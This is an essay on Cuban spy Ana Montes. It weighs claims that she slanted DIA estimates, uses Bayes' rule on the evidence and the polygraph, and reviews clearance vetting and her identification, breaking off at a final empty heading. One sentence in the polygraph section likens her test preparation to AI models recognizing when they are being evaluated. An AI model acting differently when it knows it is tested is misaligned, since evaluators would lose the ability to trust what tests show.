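Cuba may also have shaped the evidence that all of them used. *Cuban Spy Damage* (Gertz, 2006) quotes unclassified lines from the official damage assessment, which stated that Montes told the Cubans what the United States did not know and served as a "feedback loop." That could have helped Cuba plan a campaign of concealment and deception.

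Analysts outside the Pentagon thought less of Montes than her own agency did, so they had less reason to defer to her. Their agreement with her is good evidence that Cuba's conventional forces were weak, since a rusting fleet is hard to disguise, but much weaker evidence for the judgments about Cuban intentions.

### Who has accused her, and what they could have known

John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made the best-known accusation in his speech of 6 May 2002, *Beyond the Axis of Evil* (Bolton 2002). He called the 1998 report unbalanced and put much of the blame on Cuban intelligence operations, including the recruitment of Montes, who he said had helped to draft it.

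Bolton held high office and could have learned from classified sources what part she had played, but he could not have relied on the damage assessment, which had barely begun. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the Director of Central Intelligence ordered it on 17 April 2002, less than three weeks before the speech, and approved its terms of reference only in August. Bolton did not identify a sentence that Montes had distorted. He inferred from her spying that the report was slanted, but that inference needs evidence. He also had a reason to discredit a mild report, since he used the same speech to accuse Cuba of pursuing biological weapons.

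Brian Latell, formerly the CIA's top Latin America analyst, is more specific. Peters summarizes two examples from his book *After Fidel*. In 1989 a Cuban court convicted several senior military officers, officially for drug trafficking. Montes accepted that explanation, while Latell believed that Castro was purging political rivals. In 1993 she argued that the Cuban military wanted closer relations with the United States, although according to Latell the evidence available at the time suggested the opposite.

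Latell's view should be taken seriously because he was a senior analyst of the same region, with access to secret reporting, when Montes held these views. In the public debate, he comes closest to the loyal analyst with whom one would want to compare her. But the 1989 example is weak, because Montes was covering El Salvador and Guatemala at the time of the trials and did not take over Cuba until 1993. The two explanations are also compatible, since a dictator who wants to be rid of people can prosecute them for trafficking they really did.

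The example from 1993 is better evidence of slanting. If Washington had believed that Cuban officers wanted closer ties, it might have preferred contact to pressure, which would have suited Havana. Latell also says that Montes went against the evidence, not just that he read it differently. But nobody has published the evidence he had in mind, and he wrote his book after her arrest, when anyone who had argued with her could attribute the disagreement to her spying.

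Michelle Van Cleave was in a better position to know than either man, since she oversaw the damage assessment as head of US counterintelligence. She testified at a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing on 17 May 2012, published as *Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare* (2012), that Montes had been able to "influence estimates about Cuba in her conversations with colleagues."

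Van Cleave's remark is the strongest public evidence of influence, but it is narrowly worded. She did not name an estimate, give an example or say that the influence had made any estimate wrong. She may have known more than she could say, because the damage assessment was still highly classified and her former employer had to clear her written statement before the committee could publish it. Her remark also suggests that a later check of Montes's papers could miss some of her influence. If Montes changed an estimate by talking to its author, the change would appear under that person's name.

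Christopher Simmons, a retired DIA counterintelligence officer, testified beside her. He spoke about Montes as a thief of secrets, though people sometimes cite the two witnesses together on her influence. He accused Montes of trying to get American and allied soldiers killed in El Salvador. Asked whether Cuba had other agents in the DIA, he said that its doctrine called for three in such an agency, and that the Cubans would use someone like Montes to report on the analysts' side. His answer describes a source inside the analytic staff and does not imply that the Cubans asked her to change what the staff wrote, although they may have.

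The most far-reaching accusation comes from Otto Reich, a former assistant secretary of state who later became president of the Center for a Free Cuba. He claims that Montes's handlers gave her disinformation, that she put it into government reports, and that it continued to affect policy long after her imprisonment. Reich could have seen classified material while in office, but he doesn't identify any report or false statement. His claim also goes further than the damage assessment's published line about the feedback loop, which concerns what Havana could do with the information she provided.

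Calzon does give an example of lasting influence. In April 2013 Representative Kathy Castor asked President Obama to take Cuba off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. According to Calzon, her letter used a passage that drew on the 1998 report to argue that if Cuba was no threat to national security, it no longer sponsored terrorism. The example shows that people were still citing the report fifteen years later. But the DIA had concluded that Cuba posed no significant *military* threat. It had not discussed whether Cuba sponsored terrorism, so the inference about terrorism did not come from Montes.

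### Estimates after her arrest

Peters sensibly argues that if Montes had been holding down American estimates of the Cuban threat, they should have risen once she was gone, especially under George W. Bush, whose administration was hostile to Castro. But when Peters reviewed Scott Carmichael's 2007 book about the investigation, the Pentagon had still not updated its 1998 report, even though a harsher one would have suited the administration politically.

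This is weak evidence against a large slant. Agencies leave old papers alone for many reasons, and after 2001 the Pentagon had more urgent subjects than the Cuban navy. Peters also relied on public facts and had no access to the classified estimates that might have replaced the report in practice.

The history of the biological weapons judgment is more informative because the agencies did return to that question. *U.S. Says Cuba Has Limited Germ Weapons Effort* (Brugger, 2002) reported that Bolton, in his 2002 speech, charged that Cuba was pursuing biological weapons capabilities and might be helping other states do the same. This went beyond the DIA's 1998 report, which had described only what Cuba's laboratories *could* support.

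Montes's removal may not explain the change, though it looks like what one would expect after a Cuban agent was removed. Secretary of State Colin Powell called Bolton's charge old news, which a senator disputed at the hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Cuba's Pursuit of Biological Weapons* (2002). If Powell was right, American agencies already suspected a weapons effort while Montes was at the DIA, and she had not kept the suspicion out of their estimates.

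The harsher judgment did not last. Joseph Cirincione, a weapons specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Threats Overstated by Bush Official, Critics Contend* (2003) that Bolton had gone far beyond what anyone knew about Cuba. When Bush nominated Bolton as ambassador to the United Nations in 2005, senators examined the drafting of the speech in detail. According to the Arms Control Association, they found subtle but important differences between his first draft and the version he delivered, which intelligence officials had cleared. Peters reports that the agencies unanimously concluded that same year that it was "unclear whether Cuba has an active offensive biological warfare effort now," or had ever had one.

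Four years after Montes's arrest, agencies that knew she had spied for Cuba were less confident of a Cuban weapons effort than Bolton had been in 2002. That makes it unlikely that she had been hiding an obvious program, but it does not prove that Cuba had no program. The agencies wrote "unclear" because they did not know, and Montes may have been partly responsible, since she had told Havana how the United States collected intelligence on the island. The agencies had also just been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons and may have grown more cautious in judging other countries' programs.

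The judgment about Cuba's conventional forces has held up even longer. In 2026 the Trump administration again called Cuba an active threat, but according to the American Security Project, the State Department's case is that Cuba acts against the United States through espionage and support for left-wing terrorists, without using conventional forces. WLRN's *U.S. intelligence shows Cuba acquiring 300+ drones, weighs possible U.S. attack* (2026) relays an Axios report about Cuban drones and Iranian military advisers in Havana. Cuba's embassy responded by asserting a right of self-defense. Brian Fonseca of Florida International University, quoted by To Vima, thinks the U.S. government leaked the story to make Cuba look like an imminent threat, and that the Cuban military would never strike first. Even if the story is accurate, drones that Cuba acquired in the 2020s would not be evidence that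 the DIA underrated its forces in 1998.

### Her denial and the re-examination of her work

Montes told her debriefers that she had not slanted her reporting. Her plea agreement gives the denial some value, but she was not a neutral judge of Cuba. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, she told the same debriefers that Cuba's government "hurt no people." An analyst who believed that could have underrated Cuban threats for years and sincerely denied doing it. At best, her denial is evidence that she did not slant her work on purpose.

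In February 2003 an unnamed senior DIA official told The Washington Times that investigators were checking "every product [Montes] was involved in authoring" for signs of slant. But the newspaper also wrote that the damage assessment covered only some of the hundreds of reports she had produced, so it is unclear how many were reviewed. It added that unnamed agency officials had for years said the DIA's analysis of Cuba was biased toward making Havana look unthreatening. This suggests that colleagues complained about the slant of the work as well as Montes's manners. However, the officials gave no examples, and the article gets the month of her arrest wrong.

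The government has published no finding on whether Montes slanted her assessments. The terms of reference for the damage assessment directed the team to identify the secrets Montes had put at risk, which is a different task from judging whether her papers were fair. The team may have treated the papers as a side issue or left them to the DIA. The unclassified lines that Gertz quotes do not mention slanted products. Kilroy, writing in 2023, searched the National Security Archive and the CIA's archives for a redacted copy of what appears to be this assessment and found none. Carmichael, the DIA investigator who had pursued Montes, offers only conjecture in his book about whether she slanted her work, according to Peters.

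This silence makes it a little less likely that the reviewers found anything blatant. Several of the officials who have spoken about the case wanted a tougher policy toward Cuba, and a clear example of a doctored assessment would have helped them. Van Cleave spoke to a sympathetic committee in 2012 and mentioned only conversations. But a good example might well be secret for the same reason that the original paper was, and the DIA would not have wanted to reveal that it had published Cuban propaganda. If the reviewers found a mild slant, or could not decide, the public record would probably look the same.

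### What a loyal analyst would have written

Showing that Montes slanted an assessment would require comparing it with what a competent, loyal analyst would have written from the same reports at the same time. Nobody has published such a comparison. Most of the public argument uses the easier test of whether the judgment helped Havana.

A judgment can help Havana and still be correct, so a favorable assessment does not by itself show that Montes slanted it. Castro called the 1998 report "an objective report by serious people," and his praise embarrassed the Pentagon. But he would naturally praise a report that called his country no threat, whether an honest analyst or his own agent had written it. Cuba had few working aircraft and no submarines, and a loyal analyst who exaggerated its strength to avoid pleasing Castro would have slanted the evidence.

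It is unclear which way Havana would have wanted Montes to slant her assessments. She feared that the United States would invade Cuba. A report that the Cuban military was weak might have convinced Washington that Cuba was no threat, or that an invasion would be easy. The best message for Castro was that Cuba threatened nobody but could badly hurt an invader. The DIA's report comes close to that, since it also describes the core of Cuba's militias as still able to inflict heavy losses on an invading force. But this description may have been accurate, so the report's usefulness to Castro doesn't show that Montes slanted it.

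A little arithmetic helps to separate the useful examples from the useless ones. Let $S$ be the possibility that Montes slanted her work, and $N$ the possibility that she spied but wrote what she honestly thought the evidence showed. Learning that she made a particular judgment $j$ changes the odds between them as follows:

$$\frac{P(S\mid j)}{P(N\mid j)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(j\mid S)}{P(j\mid N)}$$

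The last fraction is the probability that a slanting analyst would make that judgment, divided by the probability that a straight one would. If a slanting analyst would certainly have called Cuba's conventional forces a negligible threat in 1998, and nine in ten straight analysts would have done so too, the fraction is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. The report that started the argument would then raise a 50% estimate that Montes slanted her work to only about 53%.

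Suppose that in 1993 six in ten slanting analysts would have argued that Cuban officers wanted closer ties with the United States, but only two in ten straight analysts would have. A slanting analyst would then be three times as likely as a straight one to make the argument, so making it would raise the probability that Montes was slanting her work from 50% to 75%. These figures are invented, but they show why Latell's little-known second example matters more than the famous report. The strength of the evidence depends on how far Montes departed from what other informed people would have concluded, not on how much Castro liked the result.

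Even the 75% is too high, because Latell did not pick his examples at random. If an honest analyst makes 215 checkable judgments on Cuba and understates the threat in 20% of them, as in the earlier calculation, she makes 43 mistakes that favor Havana. A critic looking for two such mistakes will find them even though she did not slant her work. Latell's examples are weak evidence without knowledge of how often Montes erred in the other direction and how often her loyal colleagues erred in Cuba's favor.

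The government could still attempt a fair comparison. It presumably has many of Montes's papers and the reports they were based on. Reviewers could mix her papers with work by other analysts, remove the names, and ask specialists to mark judgments that the evidence did not support. Removing the names would be necessary because readers who knew the author was a Cuban agent would tend to see caution as a sign of deception. A second group could write new assessments from the same reports without seeing hers. Her early drafts and other agencies' comments on them would be especially valuable because they would show what she had tried to say before anyone corrected her.

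## Clearance investigations and the polygraph

Security officials, not the people who edited Montes's papers, decided whether to trust her with secrets. They examined her in 1980, 1986, 1991 and again in 1996 and 1997, and she took a polygraph test in 1994. She kept her access every time, although some of these officials had concerns about her.

### How someone gets a clearance

A security clearance is a decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The research organization RAND divides the process into as many as six steps. An agency offers someone a job and sponsors the clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and, if necessary, gives fingerprints. Officials quickly screen the applicant and may grant interim access. Investigators then check records and interview the applicant and people who know her. An adjudicator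 reads the results and decides whether she is eligible. If she is, the agency enrolls her in a system that keeps checking on her.

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Most agencies adjudicate the results themselves.

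Adjudicators follow national guidelines, and the version that took effect in 2017 covers thirteen subjects, including debt, drugs, crime, foreign influence and allegiance to the United States. According to the guidelines, there is no positive test for allegiance, so adjudicators can look only for signs of disloyalty, such as support for espionage or for overthrowing the government by force. The guideline on foreign influence covers relatives, friends or property abroad that another government could use to pressure someone, and the one on personal conduct covers lying on the questionnaire. Adjudicators must weigh all of this together and resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

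Montes would have been hard to reject for foreign influence even under the current wording, since she had no relatives or property in Cuba. Her opinions were not disqualifying either, because opposing the Contra war was legal and common. From 1985 on she was seriously violating the allegiance standard, but only in secret. Investigators had information they could use against her only on personal conduct.

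Interim access lets people start work before their investigations are finished. Officials grant it on partial information, such as a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. About 80 percent of workers who go through vetting start this way, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform. The figure is rough because only about half the agencies submitted data the previous quarter. Interim access is understandable when a Top Secret clearance can take more than half a year. But if investigators later find a problem, the agency has to remove an employee, which is harder than declining to hire an applicant.

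For decades, investigators repeated the process periodically, about every five years for people with Top Secret access. These reinvestigations gave the DIA two more chances to reconsider Montes.

### What officials learned about Montes

The FBI investigated Montes for the Justice Department in 1980 and cleared her. She had worked at the department for less than a year and would not meet a Cuban intelligence officer for another four years, so the result may well have been correct. But it also left her with a top-secret clearance, which made her more useful to the Cubans when they later found her as a graduate student with strong opinions.

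Jim Popkin, a journalist who wrote a book about Montes, says in SpyCast's *Code Name Blue Wren* (2023) that a colleague of hers at the Justice Department told FBI background investigators she was disloyal to the United States. According to Popkin, the DIA knew this and hired her anyway. He does not name the colleague or date the interview. If it took place in 1980, the warning can only have been about her opinions, because she had not yet done anything for Cuba. The warning was correct if it came around the time she moved to the DIA, though probably by luck.

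The DIA hired Montes in September 1985 without a polygraph. According to RANE's *The Cuban Spy Network in the U.S. Government* (2013), she had listed Marta Velazquez as a character reference. Velazquez was the fellow student who had introduced her to the Cubans and was allegedly a Cuban agent herself, so any investigator who called her would have received an unreliable reference.

The Department of Defense Inspector General later traced the history of Montes's file. In 1986, when she was already at the DIA, investigators found that she had misstated her academic degree, and doubts arose about her trustworthiness. Officials referred the matter for further action, but the referral lapsed and she kept her job. In her 1991 reinvestigation, an adjudicator again questioned her honesty but renewed her access. She passed a polygraph in 1994. Her last reinvestigation, in 1996 and 1997, found no problems,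 even though a coworker had reported suspicions about her in 1996.

The officials who had known her longest were the least worried about her, possibly because each favorable decision made the next one easier. By 1997 her file showed more than a decade of access without a known leak, two earlier renewals, a passed polygraph and a series of awards. Most of this record, like her run of well-reviewed papers, came from checks that a careful spy could pass in the same way each time, so it was weaker evidence of loyalty than it looked.

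### Signals that officials missed and signals they discounted

Officials missed the most serious facts, that Montes was working for Cuba and had secretly gone there in 1985. The Cubans had prepared for questions about the trip. RANE reports that before flying home, Montes and Velazquez took tourist photographs of each other in Madrid to support the story that they had spent the time in Spain.

At least one person outside the conspiracy could have told background investigators that Montes had made an undisclosed trip to Cuba, a hostile country. Ana Colón, a friend from Montes's year in Spain (her name appears as Coln in the reprint), told the Washington Post that Montes had confided that she visited Cuba and had a fling with her guide there. Montes also told her about the DIA job. A few days later Montes cut her off, and Colón called and wrote for two and a half years without getting an answer,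 according to The Tico Times. But investigators start from the names an applicant gives them, and Montes had good reason to leave out Colón's.

The signals that officials saw and discounted were much weaker: the Justice Department colleague's opinion, the misstated degree, and two sets of doubts about her honesty. Officials also knew something about her politics. Chris Simmons, the former DIA counterintelligence officer, told WTOP's *City of Secrets* that security officers had warned her and others to stop attending certain events because they were at risk there. By his account, the others stopped, but Montes refused until the agency threatened to fire her.

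It is easy to be too hard on the adjudicators here. Suppose that one cleared employee in 1,000 is a spy, and that spies are five times as likely as honest employees to raise doubts about their truthfulness. An employee who raises such doubts then has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. The other 199 are people who exaggerated on a form or gave a bad interview. (The factor of five is a guess, and perhaps a generous one, since a spy has more reason than anyone to fill in her forms correctly.)

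The DIA could have turned Montes down without concluding that she was a spy. The adjudicator had to decide whether to trust her with secrets, and an applicant who misstates her degree has given some reason not to. In 1985 the DIA could easily have chosen somebody else. By 1986 it would have had to remove an employee over a false claim about her education, and by 1991 a good analyst whose supervisors were pleased with her. I don't blame the 1991 adjudicator very much. Dropping the 1986 referral is harder to defend, because following it up would have taken only some investigators' time.

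### What a screening polygraph measures

A polygraph records physical reactions such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares the reactions to different questions and infers whether the person is lying. No known physical reaction is unique to lying. An honest employee who fears losing her job can react strongly to a question about espionage, and a calm liar may hardly react at all.

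Polygraph screening is harder than questioning a suspect about a known crime. A police examiner can ask about a particular burglary, but a security examiner usually has no specific event in mind and must ask broad questions, such as whether the employee has had secret contact with a foreign intelligence service. The DIA gave Montes a screening test that it calls a counterintelligence-scope polygraph because the test leaves out most questions about private life.

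The standard scientific assessment is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the research that a panel of scientists wrote for the government. The panel called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak," but found that examiners did clearly better than chance in 52 sets of laboratory data. The median accuracy index was 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar will produce a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person.

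The trouble is the base rate, meaning the share of employees who really are spies. The panel imagined an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the laboratory median. The agency still has to choose how suspicious a chart must be before it counts as a failure:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
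|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | about 1,600 | 2 | about 1 in 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | about 40 | 8 | about 1 in 20 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of spies who fail and $f$ the share of innocent employees who fail, then

$$P(\text{spy}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

With the strict threshold, $b$ is 0.001, $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.16, so the chance that someone who fails is a spy is 0.0008 divided by 0.1606, or about 0.5 percent. Failing the test multiplies the odds that somebody is a spy by five, which is useful, but the odds start so low that nearly everyone who fails is still innocent. If only one employee in 10,000 is a spy, someone who fails has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one.

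An agency could test the 1,600 again. If the second test's errors were independent of the first's, it would clear all but about 256 of the innocent employees and still catch six of the eight spies. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who panics when an examiner mentions espionage will probably panic again, especially after failing once. In practice, the agency would have to investigate hundreds of loyal people or adopt the lenient threshold and miss most of the spies.

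A passed test is also weak evidence of loyalty. Passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200 under the strict threshold, and only to about 1 in 1,250 under the lenient one.

### The test that Montes passed

Montes took her polygraph in March 1994, nine years after she began spying. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who later pursued her, wrote that she passed "seemingly with flying colors." The quotation appears in *Ignoring Science After Cuban Spy Ana Belen Montes Beat the Polygraph* (2016), an article on a website that campaigns against polygraph testing. After her arrest, the DIA would not tell The Miami Herald whether she had ever taken a polygraph.

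Montes had prepared for the polygraph long before she took it. The indictment of Velazquez, reported by Courthouse News, alleges that the two women asked Cuban intelligence for "practice" polygraphs while they were in Cuba in April 1985. Popkin says Montes insisted on the training because she meant to apply for more sensitive jobs. The accounts agree that she sought it before the DIA hired her.

Whether the training helped is unknown. Under the lenient threshold in the National Research Council's example, eight in ten spies pass, and that calculation does not assume any training. Montes could have passed just because the test misses many spies. The training does show that she expected a test and had time to prepare. The same problem arises with AI models that can recognize when someone is evaluating them.

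Her polygraph result may have done some harm. WTOP reports that security officials were concerned about her access to sensitive information but had no concrete reason to think she was passing it on, and that she had passed a polygraph. Critics quoted by The Miami Herald warned that the test gives counterintelligence units a false sense of security. If officials treated her pass as strong evidence, they gave it far more weight than the arithmetic supports.

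### Why agencies still use it

Agencies reply that detecting lies from the charts is only part of the polygraph's purpose. The prospect of a test may deter spies from applying and employees from breaking the rules, and people often admit things to an examiner that they left off their forms. The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph could be useful in these ways. Even if the machine is inaccurate, investigators can check what people admit, and the test can deter people as long as they believe it works.

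This is a reasonable defense, but it applies best to people unlike Montes. An applicant who is nervous about past drug use may confess to it. Someone who has asked a foreign service for practice tests has already decided to lie, and Montes responded to the prospect of a polygraph by training for one rather than giving up. Deterrence is also hard to measure. The test may have kept a few less determined people out of the DIA, but there is no record of spies who decided not to apply.

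Congress directed the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to revise its polygraph program in light of the scientists' report. Years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the program to abolishing screening.

### Continuous vetting in 2026

The government has changed the rest of the clearance process more than the polygraph. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, it has replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Computers regularly check records on cleared employees and alert officials to possible problems, such as an arrest or a large unpaid debt. Officials then decide whether the problem matters. This is an improvement because, under the old system, an employee arrested a month after her reinvestigation could go years before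 anyone in security asked about it.

DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). At that point, continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the people it is meant to cover. The council expects to enroll the rest, most of whom hold less sensitive jobs, by September 2028. All national security personnel were already enrolled, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce*, so an analyst in Montes's position would be under continuous vetting today.

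The council nevertheless rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Those improvements depend on a new computer system that the Pentagon originally expected to finish in 2019. Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*, told Congress that the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on that system and the older ones it is meant to replace, and expected to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their continuous vetting.

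Clearances are getting faster. Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases, a new Top Secret clearance took 206 days on average in early 2025, against a goal of 114. A year later, the comparable time was 148 days, according to the council's figures. DCSA is also using AI for some of the work. One of its officials said the aim is for AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

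Czyz testified that alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by mid-2025. During one quarter of 2026, the number waiting for a follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts keep their employees from moving to new jobs, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, of which 92 percent were low-risk and 2 percent were high-risk. That 2 percent is still about 10,000 alerts, and very few of them can involve spies. The polygraph has the same base-rate problem, but an alert about an arrest gives investigators a fact they can check.

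GAO examined 305 statistics used to oversee personnel vetting, drawn from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024, and found that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. For continuous vetting, the share was 86 percent. The intelligence director's office had still not fixed the problem in July 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). These errors make it hard for Congress to know how well the system works, though they do not mean that individual alerts are wrong. Even accurate figures on speed and enrollment would not show how many disloyal employees the system misses.

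### What continuous vetting would have shown about Montes

Criminal and terrorism databases would have shown nothing, since Montes had no known arrests and her crimes were secret. Financial records would have revealed little, since the Cubans gave her only nominal payments. Her credit history did include a 1996 application for credit at a computer store, which later interested the FBI when it was looking for someone who had bought a particular laptop. An automated system would have treated it as an ordinary purchase. The same checks might well have flagged a highly paid spy such as Aldrich Ames.

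Travel records are more promising, but Montes's trips would probably not have stood out to an investigator who didn't already suspect her. She went to Cuba at least four times. The DIA approved two of the trips, and she made the other two through Europe with false papers. American records of the 1985 journey would have shown a vacation in Spain. She also met her handlers on Caribbean islands, where many Washington office workers vacation. An investigator who already suspected her could have compared the dates of those trips with the movements of Cuban officers.

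The DIA more or less knew Montes's political views, and holding them was legal, so it would have learned little new from the public records and social media that might reveal her politics if she were a student today. An automated education check could have caught the misstated degree sooner, perhaps before she started work. That might have mattered, because the agency could then have rejected her application rather than having to remove her from her job.

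The other warnings about Montes came from people, including the colleague at the Justice Department and the coworker in 1996. Continuous vetting can include such reports, and they can prompt an investigation, but only if somebody makes them. Monitoring what employees do on their computers is a separate program. The end of periodic reinvestigations removed a routine occasion for investigators to ask colleagues about an employee who had not triggered an alert. That loss may be small, since two reinvestigations failed to expose Montes. Still, the 1991 reinvestigation led an adjudicator to question her honesty, which a search of court and credit records would probably not have done.

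## How counterintelligence identified Montes

### The shootdown and the coworker's report

The coworker who reported Montes in 1996 had noticed how she behaved around the time Cuban fighters shot down two planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue that February. The Cuban exile group, based in Florida, began in 1991 as a volunteer air patrol that looked for refugees on rafts, and it turned to protest when fewer people fled by sea. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, its president, José Basulto, flew over Havana in July 1995 and scattered leaflets and religious objects, and the group dropped more leaflets on two nights in January 1996. On 24 February, Basulto led three small planes toward Cuba, with a flight plan that described the trip as a search for rafters. Basulto returned safely, but the fighters shot down the two planes behind him, seven minutes apart, and killed the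 four people aboard.

Earlier that month several retired American generals and admirals had visited Cuba with the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank whose delegations met Cuban officials every year. On 23 February, the day before the shootdown, US government employees debriefed the center's representatives at a meeting Montes had arranged. Within a day or so of the shootdown, someone from the center told the press that the US government shared the blame.

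On Sunday 25 February the Joint Staff called Montes to the Pentagon to work on the crisis. The coworker had heard secondhand that she took a phone call there in the evening, became visibly agitated and left at eight, two hours early. Montes later said she had been exhausted and had gone home sometime between eight and ten.

In April the coworker reported his suspicion that Cuban intelligence had orchestrated the whole sequence to sway American opinion, and that Montes had helped. He based this mainly on four facts, one of which the government has redacted. The other three were that she had criticized US policy toward Cuba, that she had arranged the meeting, and that the center had then blamed Washington. This was thin evidence, since a Cuba analyst is an obvious person to set up a debriefing of people just back from Cuba. The DIA later told the Inspector General that the coworker had questioned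 her personal views on Cuba, not her loyalty.

A DIA special agent interviewed Montes on 13 November 1996, about seven months after the coworker's report. Montes first thought the interview was part of her routine reinvestigation. She relaxed when she realized it was about the shootdown, and she answered every question satisfactorily. Other officials who knew about the February meeting confirmed her account, and the agent could not substantiate the allegations.

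The agent may well have been right about those allegations. Nobody has shown publicly that Montes had anything to do with the shootdown, and she could have spied for Cuba for eleven years without taking part in it. The coworker correctly suspected Montes, but because of a theory that is still unproven.

### The search for an unidentified agent

Separately, the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent somewhere in the American government. It did not know the agent's name, sex or employer. Censors have removed most of the official history of this search, including the date it began.

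Some of the obstacles are visible despite the redactions. In 1995 the FBI needed a contact in the Defense Department for a redacted matter that the Inspector General discusses under counterespionage against Cuba. An Air Force investigator took the job. The FBI agents he met were surprised to learn that the department had no central personnel database. He had no authority to look at records outside the Air Force, so the Army and the Navy supplied representatives too, but none of them could look up civilian employees of the defense agencies, including Montes.

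FBI officials meeting in April 1998 agreed that their best lead was a trip the spy had made to Guantanamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. Few people go there, so a passenger list for the right dates might have shortened the search by years. But the military's Air Mobility Command routinely destroyed its travel records after six months, so investigators got nothing from them.

Investigators also started with the wrong agency, judging early on that the agent most likely worked at the CIA. An FBI supervisor defended his team to the Inspector General, explaining that they were eliminating possibilities methodically and had not yet reached two other agencies on their list. Both names are redacted. If one was the DIA, the FBI might eventually have found Montes without help.

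The FBI had another clue that it could not interpret, a reference to something called "safe." A DIA employee would have immediately thought of SAFE (Support for the Analyst's File Environment), a classified message system that the agency's analysts used. The DIA acknowledged that an FBI agent had no particular reason to make that connection.

The Inspector General found at least eleven examples of managers' indifference to sharing counterespionage information, and several cases of rivalry and personal dislike between officials. Censors have blacked out nearly all of them, so outsiders can't judge who was most at fault. In one surviving example, the defense side told its first liaison officer at the FBI's national security division not to be too aggressive, because it finally had someone at the FBI and did not want him thrown out. The Inspector General concluded that reluctance to share vital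 information had let Montes keep spying fairly comfortably for several years.

Investigators had good reason to hold information closely. Anyone who learned of the search might warn the Cubans, and if the agent worked in the Defense Department, sharing leads there could have tipped her off. But the leads were not safe at the FBI either, because Robert Hanssen, who was spying for Moscow, worked there. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), Hanssen later denied having told his handlers about the investigation of a Cuban spy. Holstad, a member of the team that questioned him, called the months between Hanssen's arrest and Montes's "excruciating."

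### How the clues reached the DIA

The official account of the breakthrough is a section headed "Serendipity," which censors have almost entirely blacked out. The public knows about it mainly from Jim Popkin's book and from FBI agent Peter Lapp.

Popkin's central figure is Elena Valdez, a pseudonym for a Cuban-American analyst at the NSA, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. SpyTalk's *The Perfect Spy Was a Cuban Agent* summarizes his account. Valdez learned from decrypted Cuban radio messages that an unidentified agent had visited Guantanamo at a certain time and bought a Toshiba laptop, and that Cuba had paid off the agent's college loan. She briefed the FBI, but after two years she decided that it was getting nowhere.

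Lapp says in Spyscape's *The Queen of Cuba, Part 2* that the pace of the investigation frustrated Valdez and that she made friends at the DIA. She arranged to meet Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator, without her superiors' oversight and at some risk to her career. Spyscape's *Ana Montes*, drawing on Popkin, also describes the case as having stalled for years.

This story depends heavily on Valdez's own recollection, and it may exaggerate the role of a determined outsider because that makes a better book. But Lapp's agreement is more persuasive because he worked for the agency that looks worst in the story. The timing also fits, since about two and a half years passed between the FBI's meeting in April 1998 and September 2000, when the Inspector General says the DIA became seriously interested in Montes.

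The DIA told the Inspector General that its investigators identified Montes on the same day they learned the FBI's basic clues. They used her travel vouchers to confirm a trip, presumably to Guantanamo, though censors have blacked out the destination. The FBI squad rejected her as a suspect, and the DIA's investigators needed several contentious meetings to change its mind. On 13 October 2000 they presented evidence that the FBI accepted as enough to go ahead.

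The Inspector General thought that a formal written referral to FBI headquarters might have got a faster response. The DIA answered that the FBI usually took three to nine months to respond to such referrals. The DIA's position is more convincing, since its informal approach succeeded in about a month.

It is less clear whether the coworker's 1996 report helped. Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst who had disputed Montes's judgments on Cuba, read the redacted official review for *New revelations about Cuban spy Ana Montes* (2014) and saw no sign that the earlier doubts about her had contributed to her exposure. Yet *On trail of a superspy on the payroll of Cuba* (Davis, 2007) dates the start of Carmichael's investigation to 1996. The coworker's report led nowhere at the time, but it may be why Carmichael thought of Montes when he heard about a Cuban agent who had been to Guantanamo. That would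 explain how the DIA named her within a day.

The FBI gave Montes a different account of the original lead. When agents confronted her on the day of her arrest, they said they had information from a senior official in Cuban intelligence. Latell concludes that the source was probably a serving Cuban officer who had turned or been compromised, not a defector. He may be right, but the agents had good reason to hide from a suspect that the NSA had read coded Cuban messages. Both accounts could also be true, since a Cuban source might have helped the Americans read the messages. The public can't tell where the lead came from because "Serendipity" is blacked out.

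### What kind of evidence identified her

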